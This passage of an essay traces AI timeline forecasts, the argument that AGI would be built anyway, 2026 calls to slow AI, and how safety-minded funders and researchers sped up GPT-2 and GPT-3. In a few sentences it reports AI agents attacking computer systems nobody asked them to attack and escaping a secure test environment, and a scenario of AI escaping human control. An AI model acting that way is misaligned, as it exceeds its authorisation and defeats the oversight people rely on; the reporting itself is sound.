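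Not every review found large errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a group made up mostly of junior AI professionals who expected HLMI by 2040. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skill were mostly accurate, and people with short and long timelines did about equally well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care. Their median for HLMI was 2030. The similar scores over one year are a reason not to read too much into any of these reviews. People can agree about next year's test results and disagree by decades about when machines will do every job, because they disagree about what comes after the tests.

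*AI 2027*, the boldest recent scenario, has also held up fairly well. Published in April 2025, it describes AI beginning to automate AI research and escaping human control. A self-assessment in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They had revised their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November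 2026.

Serious forecasters still disagreed by more than 20 years in 2026, even with working systems to study. The expert panel answered before METR's estimate appeared, which explains some of the gap, and differing definitions explain more. Forecasters in 2016 had much less evidence, so a wide range was justified.

### Whether better forecasts were available

Muehlhauser cited a large review of past technology forecasts, which had found that extrapolating from measured trends usually beats expert judgment. In 2016 the obvious trend to extrapolate for AI was computing power, but he gave very little weight to attempts to forecast AI this way. Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, so estimates of when machines would match it ranged from "already" to the 2080s. Most AI scientists he had talked to also believed that software, not hardware, was the bottleneck.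 His caution was reasonable on that evidence, since someone extrapolating from computing power could have picked 2019 or 2060 as easily as 2028, the year Legg picked.

The surveys were more useful than Karnofsky allowed. He considered the answers of the most cited authors the best available, and their medians were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. A straight line between those points gives about 28% by 2036. Transformative AI is easier to reach than HLMI, so its chance should have been higher still. Karnofsky had reasons to discount the figure, mainly that people who answer such questions may be unusually enthusiastic. He also saw a reason to raise it: respondents might be extrapolating from past progress without allowing for the money and researchers pouring into the field, and this is what happened. His "at least 10%" was compatible with all of this, but many readers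 must have taken it as "about 10%". A central estimate of 25% or 30% would have been defensible in 2016, and it would have made acceleration look considerably worse.

After 2017 the evidence for shorter timelines grew, and people at the labs saw it first. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run AI at Tesla, wrote to Musk that computing power was probably necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". He pointed out that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. That May OpenAI researchers reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three to four months since 2012. In January 2020 another OpenAI team showed that a language model's errors fall smoothly and predictably as its size, training data and computing power increase, and GPT-3 followed within months.

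The 2018 and 2020 results were public, and they made it likely that AI would keep improving for as long as companies kept paying for larger training runs. They did not show how large a run AGI would need, which Cotra tried to estimate. Her report still gave a median around 2050. In 2021, Karnofsky's published figure for AGI by 2036 was "more than 10%", almost the same as in 2016, although a quarter of the time to 2036 had passed and GPT-3 had appeared. Both were thorough and asked outsiders for criticism, so carelessness does not explain the failure. Cotra did not revise her median to 2040 until 15 months after Anthropic raised its first round. At the time of that round, the most careful estimate from the investors' own circle was a median of 2050, but two years of scaling results pointed to an earlier date.

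## The claim that AGI would be built anyway

Anyone who thought AGI might arrive within 20 years had reason to worry about bringing it closer. A founder could answer that one more lab would hardly change the date, because somebody else was going to build AGI anyway. Altman opened his pitch to Musk that way in May 2015, and people in AI safety were still making versions of the argument seven years later. But "it would be built anyway" can mean four things:

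1. Somebody will build AGI eventually.
2. Nobody can stop it.
3. Without the new lab, AGI would arrive at about the same time.
4. Without the new lab, AGI would arrive in about the same way, from someone less careful.

A person can believe any of these and reject the next.

### What the case for a lab requires

The case for founding a lab depends on the claims about when AGI would otherwise be built and who would build it. A lab that brings AGI forward leaves everyone less time to prepare. And if the people who would otherwise have built it were as careful as the founders, the new lab adds a competitor without improving anything.

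Founding a careful lab can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if it speeds up AGI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless builder gets there first and 10% if a careful one does. A new, careful lab with a 30% chance of being first cuts the total risk from 20% to 17%. If each lost year of preparation adds two percentage points, the lab reduces the risk overall only if it brings AGI forward by less than 18 months. The careless builder may also cut corners to compete. If that raises its risk to 25%, the total comes to 20.5% (0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 10%), which is worse than having no new lab, even before counting lost preparation time.

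These figures are invented, and different ones would favour the founders. But a founder needs some estimate of each quantity, and can't get one just from knowing that AGI will come or that nobody can prevent it.

### The arguments for inevitability

The best-known argument for this claim is the technological completion conjecture, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop. The book partly motivated OpenAI's founding, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

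The conjecture supports only the claim that somebody will build AGI eventually. It does not specify who or when, and it assumes that research continues, so it cannot show that nobody could stop research. Bostrom also described how scientists respond when a policymaker proposes cutting funds for a dangerous field. They say the cut is futile, because the more powerful a technology promises to be, the more certain it is that somebody, somewhere, will want to develop it. Bostrom did not accept this argument. He argued that the order in which technologies arrive matters, so society should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them.

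A second argument was that companies stood to make a great deal of money from AGI and governments might want it for military power. There was also some evidence that the next builder in line would be less careful. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include an April 2016 exchange in which a New York Times reporter asked Musk's office to comment on public remarks by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and thought machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up". Facebook was already spending heavily on AI research, so a supporter could reasonably fear what it would do with a lead.

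Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, made a bleak version of the incentive argument in 2022. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Elsewhere he estimated that two years after the leading developer could build such a system, five others could too. His argument comes closest to supporting the claim that AGI would arrive at about the same time anyway. But he was describing a late stage, with several labs close behind the leader, and even then he allowed a year or two of delay. Far fewer organisations were trying to build AGI in 2015, so his estimate is weak evidence of what would have changed if OpenAI's founders had stayed out.

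The remaining argument was that governments would not help. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought that trying to slow AI through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to backfire by making AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, this pessimism was common among people worried about AI, partly because few of them could name a policy they were sure would help. This uncertainty was a fair reason to doubt any particular proposal, but the pessimism rested mostly on guesses about politics, since very few people had asked a government to slow AI and been refused.

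### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gave the fullest reply in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought many people in AI safety had dismissed slowing AI without seriously considering it. She argued that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and that caution or ethics often delays even the valuable ones. Her examples included nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning.

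Some technologies have been delayed for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers learning to combine DNA from different organisms halted some of their own experiments and then agreed on rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Countries have mostly avoided genetically altering babies, even though they never signed a joint agreement against it. A scientist in China who altered babies' genes went to prison.

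Grace added that a technology can go undeveloped even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. If profit and need were enough to make a technology inevitable, somebody would have developed penicillin much sooner.

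Her examples show that people can delay valuable technologies for decades without a world government, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Strep A trials needed a regulator's permission, and few people want a human clone, whereas a company can train AI without permission and sell it to almost anyone. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and their history supports both sides. Grace praised the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and she described how the physicist Leo Szilard and others persuaded colleagues to delay publishing nuclear research that could help Germany. But Szilard also urged the US government to start work on a bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first.

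AI also resembled her cases more closely in 2015 than later. Hardly anyone was making money from general-purpose AI then, whereas by 2026 the leading labs had enormous revenues. Any chance of holding back AI was probably better when supporters were founding the labs than when Grace was writing.

### Whether it was a race

Many people who accepted all this still thought that holding back would let somebody worse take the lead. Grace examined that worry with three simple two-player games, in which a player spends one unit to build. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she called a "suicide race", any building destroys everything, and each player loses ten units. The third game has a 50% chance of that outcome and is otherwise an ordinary arms race. The table gives player A's average result.

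| A's choice | Rival's choice | Arms race | Certain ruin | 50% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Holds back | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Hold back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Build | Builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race A should always build, and if ruin is certain A should never build. With a 50% chance of ruin, A should do whatever the rival does. If the chance of ruin is p and the rival holds back, building gives A 9 − 20p on average, compared with 0 for holding back, so building is better only when p is below 45%. If the rival builds, building gives A −1 − 10p on average, compared with −10 for holding back, so building is better whenever p is below 90%.

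Grace warned that these payoffs were made up and that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of building. If extinction is a loss of 100 units, A should build alone only when p is below about 8%. The 90% threshold for joining a rival doesn't change, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger the rival already creates.

The games bear on OpenAI's founding because its founders believed DeepMind was already building AGI. That belief made the argument for joining look strong, but only if they added no danger themselves. Joining could add danger by hurrying the rival or bringing forward the date AGI arrives. If extinction is a loss of 100 units and the rival alone has a 10% chance of causing it, joining does more harm than good once it raises the risk of extinction by more than eight percentage points.

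Grace also tried a model in which each side splits its effort between safety and speed. She chose numbers that seemed to favour racing, including only a 7% chance that AGI would cause doom if nobody had made it safe, and a rival that put no effort into safety. The best choice was still to put all effort into safety, because she assumed that half of that work would also make the rival's system safer. A truly careless rival might ignore the work, which could change the answer. She said the models probably weren't very good, and she mainly concluded that intuition is a poor guide to whether to race.

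### Why safety advocates did not oppose the labs

Four months before Grace, Scott Alexander defended the opposite policy. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he compared people in AI safety to environmentalists who go to the same parties as oil executives. He thought the closeness was odd but mostly sensible.

His main reason was that public shame works best on companies that can feel it, which in 2022 were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in 2040 or Facebook in 2044, and then added China in 2048.

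He also valued the alliance. The labs paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most of the researchers the safety field hoped to recruit liked AI research, and he feared that a campaign against it would make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a LessWrong response named after the same comparison, added that both groups wanted a technological utopia built with AI.

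In Alexander's example, slowing the careful labs delays AGI by four years, or eight if only China is left, so the example does not support the claim that AGI would arrive at about the same time. His argument depends entirely on the next builder being less careful. He admitted that he had made up the dates and that a 30-year gap might change the answer.

His history of the labs further weakens the argument of OpenAI's founders. He wrote that safety advocates had started the leading labs themselves, and that DeepMind may have hoped to gather the best researchers in one place so that nobody had to race. OpenAI could not claim to be avoiding a race, since its creation "probably started a race". The leading lab in 2015 was DeepMind, whose co-founder Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. To argue that OpenAI was replacing somebody less careful, its founders had to point to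 Google, which owned DeepMind, rather than to DeepMind's leaders.

Alexander repeated Altman's explanation that AI could help protect humanity from asteroids. This argument doesn't depend on AGI being inevitable, because it gives a reason to build AI even if no one else would. But Alexander cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that put the risk of extinction per century at 0.0001% from asteroids and 10% from AI. Alexander thought the argument might work better for engineered plagues or nuclear war. Nick Beckstead had made the general point in 2015, when he wrote that if advanced AI came sooner and went well, the world would spend less time exposed to other dangers.

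Grace answered several of Alexander's points. She thought it was wrong to describe a call for caution as a betrayal of AI researchers, since most of them did not want to destroy the world and many agreed that AI was dangerous. She thought safety advocates who feared that the labs would punish them should say so, and that people outside the safety community could campaign anyway because they had no alliance to protect. She also argued that if the US would slow down were it not for China, then China was well placed to propose that both slow down.

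Alexander and Grace were closer on China than they seem. Alexander thought an agreement sounded "really hard", but when he said so to policy researchers, they asked whether it was harder than making superintelligence safe, and he conceded the point. Grace likewise complained that the whole field treated enormous technical problems as a challenge and political ones as a reason to give up. She also guessed that persuading the ten most important lab leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence.

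Others worried that slowing down might backfire. If computers keep improving while research is on hold, AI might advance suddenly when research resumes, leaving people less time to react. Safety work may also be more useful when researchers have advanced systems to study. Grace found both arguments plausible but thought either could be wrong.

### The regulation letter that had to wait

If enough people believe that nobody can stop AI, few will try, and the belief becomes harder to disprove. Altman's email of 24 June 2015 shows one way this could happen. He proposed holding back the public letter on regulation that he and Musk had discussed until the lab was under way. He could then present it as something that working on the lab had made him think about. The letter would set out the constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and he suspected that more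 people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

Altman had a sensible reason for this order. A letter from people who were building AI would be hard to dismiss as the worry of outsiders, and asking for rules that would bind his own lab might make him more credible. But it also meant that the lab would exist before anybody debated whether such labs needed limits, and that Altman would be asking for those limits while running an organisation that had to hire quickly and keep up with Google. The launch announcement that December did not mention regulation.

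An earlier letter would probably have achieved little. In 2015 legislators had no chatbots to worry about, and Altman would have been asking for limits on something most AI researchers thought was decades away. The delay matters more because it shows that the founders treated starting a new lab as urgent and limits on labs as something to raise later.

Much of the safety field made a similar choice. Transformer argues that its members worked quietly because they feared that public attention might start a race to superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, given that Bostrom's warning had helped inspire OpenAI. But working quietly left public debate about AI to industry lobbyists and populist politicians.

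The belief could also be self-fulfilling because it created competitors. When a founder who thinks AGI is coming anyway starts a lab, other companies have one more rival to cite as a reason they can't slow down. The absence of restraint between 2015 and 2022 doesn't prove that restraint was impossible, because the people most worried about AI had mostly not tried it. A campaign against AI development in 2015 might still have failed, since Google, Facebook and several governments had their own reasons to continue.

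### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It had 1,386 signatures by September, and the signatories included Sutskever and John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders. In 2017 Sutskever had wanted OpenAI to race ahead on hardware, but he now wanted the world to be able to slow the riskiest work.

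In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the employees' request should be uncontroversial because it was for the ability to slow down later. OpenAI replied that the world would probably need that ability at some point. Many people inside the labs therefore no longer believed that the speed of AI was beyond anyone's control. But the employees also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist.

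That month the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, took a position between the two sides. Its researchers thought people could not prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown himself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

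He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the other two needed other companies or governments to act.

Amodei did not think a slowdown would have made sense earlier. He wrote that when people proposed a pause in 2023, the question was what anyone would do with the time, because studying the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is about whether a pause was useful, not whether it was possible. If he was right, this also strengthens the case for early support, since using up those years sooner would have lost little useful safety research. But governments and the public could have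 used the time to prepare, even if researchers could not.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Grace had guessed that ten leaders would be enough, and these four were among the most important. Their agreement alone did not slow anything. Within a week, on 18 September, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the leaders had illegally agreed to slow down and that this had reduced the value of their subscriptions.

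The suit shows that rivals who try to slow down together face legal risk as well as commercial pressure, but its allegations do not establish that the companies agreed on anything or that such an agreement would be illegal. Amodei had foreseen the legal risk and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. A government could remove this risk, but President Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

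Labs have sometimes held back without an agreement among them. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect it better from theft. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

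In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The AI Futures Project, where he works, also modelled Amodei's proposed waiting periods before a new model could help build the next one. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wanted a law requiring 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran similar calculations with the project's model, so their figures are not independent of Lifland's.

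| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
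| 60–90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Amodei and Lifland were measuring different effects of the delay. Six weeks is a large sacrifice for a company whose rivals are a few months behind, but it changes very little about when AGI is built, because Anthropic's researchers kept working with the models they had and its rivals kept training. The waiting periods have a larger effect because the delay recurs with each new model.

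Lifland's estimate of two to three days is some of the best support for the idea that a single lab's choices hardly affect when AGI arrives. But it is for a partial delay by one of several nearly equal labs in 2026. We can't infer from it what difference it made to start OpenAI when DeepMind had few serious rivals, or what would happen if a leading lab stopped all its research.

Critics thought the labs could do much more. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) corrected the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the US to use the time to seek a deal with China. Amodei still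 considered stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

The US and China have at least started to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither government has committed to slower development. The talks make the agreement that Alexander called "really hard" more conceivable than it was in 2022, but they do not yet show whether the two countries could keep one.

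Nobody has stopped AI, and since the summer it has advanced faster than before. But the evidence from 2026 mostly concerns people who asked for a slowdown while continuing to build, so it cannot show whether a determined government could stop them. Even Amodei now relies less on inevitability than Altman did in 2015. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled being haunted early in his career by the question of whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that the size of the danger depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, so how they build it matters as well as whether they do.

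Amodei also denied that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", meant building safe AI before others built unsafe AI. Anthropic would set an example, and competition for staff and customers would push other companies to follow it. A lab can do this without reaching AGI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to join both races. Amodei's defence therefore still depends on the claim about when AGI would be built, because a lab whose example influences its rivals is probably also close enough to make them hurry.

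## How much the supporters' own actions sped AI up

By 2021 people who worried about AI had helped put three labs at or near the front of the field. Nobody can directly measure how much sooner AGI will arrive because of them, since that depends on what would have happened without them. But their main actions are on record, and for each one we can ask who else would have taken it, and when. Critics have focused on Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, the building of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the example those models set for other companies, and the launch of ChatGPT.

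### The $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, mainly to gain a seat on its board. OpenAI was already more than a year old, though some critics have written as if this money got it started. Moskovitz, who helped fund the foundation, answered them on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit company earlier, or that the first donors might have given more. He remembered Altman as inviting them to join in, with "no worries if not".

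A second commenter agreed that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, but thought most critics were asking whether it would have had less money or accepted worse terms. The commenter asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had cheaper ways to raise $30 million. Moskovitz replied that young companies routinely give seats to their big early backers. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down and was sceptical that it had sped anything up.

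A third commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. In the analogy, each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. The chance of at least one success in n draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A lab with no other money could buy 30 draws with the grant, for a 26% chance of success. A lab that could already afford 100 draws would go from 63% to 73%, and one that could afford 300 would gain only about one percentage point. The commenter accepted that the gain was small if OpenAI had access to far more money than the grant.

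Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had seen investors put money in because they liked the story and saw smaller milestones. OpenAI would not have needed a breakthrough worth $1 billion to replace $30 million. In theory, it could also have drawn on the $1 billion its founding donors had pledged.

OpenAI's tax filings, which the news organisation ProPublica publishes, help here. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

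| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |

OpenAI spent about $2.4 million a month in 2017 and $4.3 million a month in 2018, so $30 million would have covered twelve and a half months at the 2017 rate or seven at the 2018 rate. If the first two payments, totaling $20 million, arrived in 2017 and 2018, they covered a quarter of OpenAI's spending in those two years. OpenAI had little in reserve at the end of 2018, when its net assets would have lasted about two weeks. Without the $20 million, it would have had to cut back sharply or find new money nearly five months earlier.

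OpenAI could probably have replaced Open Philanthropy's grant with money from other donors. The $1 billion pledge is poor evidence for this, because donors gave OpenAI only about $130 million in total between 2016 and 2019, including Open Philanthropy's share. But contributions rose by half in 2018, the year Musk left the board, so OpenAI evidently had other people to ask. The filings therefore fit Moskovitz's account better than the critics'. Even on his account, the grant could have mattered by affecting when OpenAI sought investment. OpenAI set up its for-profit company in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2. If it had needed to approach investors five months earlier, it would have had to do so without GPT-2 and might have raised less.

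Another critic argued that OpenAI gained more from Open Philanthropy's endorsement than from its money. The support helped OpenAI recruit, and may have kept people worried about AI risk from denouncing it. Tax returns don't show this effect, but it may have been larger than the effect of the money, because Altman's plan for catching up with Google depended on hiring.

### Building GPT-2 and GPT-3

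The people who scaled up OpenAI's language models changed the pace of AI much more than the grant did. Several of the most important of them had joined the lab to work on safety. The journalist Karen Hao gives the fullest account in her book about OpenAI.

In 2018 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, trained GPT-1, a neural network that learned to predict the next word in a text. It got little attention. Dario Amodei's team wanted a language model that people could talk to about human values. GPT-1 was too weak for this, so they joined Radford and trained progressively larger models. The largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It could do some basic summarising and answer questions to some extent, although they had trained it only to predict words.

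Amodei's team also worked out how improvement depends on size. Researchers score a language model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, so a lower loss is better. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the loss to the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computing power used. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues reported that the loss falls as a power of each. For computing power, when the other two grow to match, the relation is roughly

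loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the loss by another 11%, and a lab can predict this before it pays for the training run. The formula does not predict which new abilities will come with a lower loss, but GPT-2 had given people at OpenAI reason to expect some.

Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest way to AGI, though probably not sufficient for it. He also knew that they might worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned about when it announced GPT-2. He therefore argued, and Altman agreed, that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. A lab well ahead of its competitors, he reasoned, would have time to make a model safe before they forced it to release one.

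Scaling up its models also helped OpenAI raise the money to scale further. In early 2019 Microsoft was considering an investment in OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was in favour, but Bill Gates was not. Gates was not excited by OpenAI's program for playing the video game *Dota 2* and saw no use for its robotic hand. He wanted a model that could digest books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, and by Hao's account this swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer, about 19 times what OpenAI had spent in 2018. OpenAI spent most of it on Microsoft's computers.

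Microsoft was also about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. At the time, researchers considered a model large if they had trained it on a few dozen. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 to train a single model, which many of his colleagues thought was absurd. Some argued that growing in smaller steps would be more scientific and more predictable. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed Amodei. Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. The result was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2.

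Amodei's part in this is easy to overstate. Sutskever had asked for thousands of GPUs as early as 2017 and would have pushed for scale without him, and Radford had started the GPT series. Given the internal opposition, though, OpenAI would likely have moved more slowly or in smaller steps if Amodei, who led its safety work, had sided with the doubters. Some critics suggest that without GPT-2, OpenAI might have lost the Microsoft deal, run out of money and shut down. That is possible, but Nadella already wanted to invest and the lab had other donors, so a smaller or later deal seems more likely than none.

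The weaker part of Amodei's argument was about the lead, which only improves safety if the lab keeps it and uses it. OpenAI soon began giving its lead away. It published the scaling laws in January 2020, described GPT-3 in May, and offered other companies paid access to the model in June. By early 2021, Amodei and several colleagues who had built GPT-3 had left to start Anthropic, so the people who had argued for a lead were now competing with OpenAI.

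The argument also depended on the assumption that someone else would soon have built large language models if OpenAI hadn't. If that assumption was wrong, OpenAI started the race it wanted to lead.

### What rivals learned from GPT-3

How much GPT-3 sped up the whole field depends on how long rivals would have taken to build such a model on their own and how long they took to copy it after seeing it work. If they would have needed three years on their own but took 18 months to copy it, OpenAI moved them forward by 18 months. If they would have built one within a year anyway, OpenAI had a head start of up to a year, and the rest of the field moved no faster than it otherwise would have.

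How long other labs took to copy GPT-3 is roughly known. DeepMind announced Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3. The dispute is over how long other labs would have taken to build a similar model without GPT-3's example.

By 2020, big technology companies already had enough money to train much larger AI models. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay from that year, put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment, so GPT-3 cost about 0.015% of that. The essay described spending $1 billion on a model 100 times larger as entirely plausible and expected big companies to follow within months. An "overhang" here means existing money and hardware that companies could quickly switch to AI once they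 decide to.

GPT-3's low cost supports both sides of the argument over whether OpenAI sped AI up. Any of a dozen companies could have afforded to build it, so surely one of them would have. But they had been able to afford it for some time, and none had built it. They lacked the belief that it would work, which OpenAI supplied.

In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that competitors could copy GPT-3 fairly easily if they wished, but that they lacked "the courage of their convictions". GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and the gains from size had not run out, which surprised most people, including him. He later wrote that he had been right. Others had imitated GPT-3, but nobody had repeated OpenAI's 100-fold increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He said this was because nobody at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling or would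 commit the resources.

Hao's reporting supports this. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind every GPT model. Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. The company's leaders did not take this up until ChatGPT alarmed them. Facebook researchers asked for similar resources, but their leaders were not interested. The large Chinese technology companies added language models to their existing research without dropping other work. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China, however good, would have got $1 billion for the technology without first explaining what it would look like and what it would be for. Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley, nobody besides OpenAI put unlimited money into scaling until after ChatGPT.

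Gwern also supplies the best evidence on the other side. Gwern observed that by 2022 several organisations had built their own GPT-3s, Facebook was giving one away, and DeepMind and Google's main AI research group were making scaling a priority. Google's largest model, PaLM, had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. All of this happened before ChatGPT, so Google's researchers did not need it to start building large models.

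The two accounts are consistent if "commit" means spending on AI at the scale of a company's main business, which rivals did only after ChatGPT. Before that, they spent what a large research project costs.

But the models of 2021 and 2022 are weak evidence of what would have happened without GPT-3, because GPT-3 helped cause them. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo arguing for larger language models. According to Hao, DeepMind then put more resources into them because of GPT-3. Better evidence has to come from before May 2020, when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, and a little exists. In February 2020 Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters, about 11 times as many as GPT-2, which was a year older. If others had kept growing their models at that rate, someone would have reached GPT-3's size in early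 2021, about nine months after OpenAI did.

That estimate is rough and probably understates how much OpenAI sped AI up. It rests on two models: GPT-2, which set off the growth, and a second built by a company that had by then invested in OpenAI. An estimate of what would have happened without OpenAI has to exclude GPT-2 as well, which leaves only much smaller models as precedents. One critic of Anthropic guessed that OpenAI's existence had shortened the time to a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and the behaviour of Google's and Facebook's leaders makes that guess hard to dismiss.

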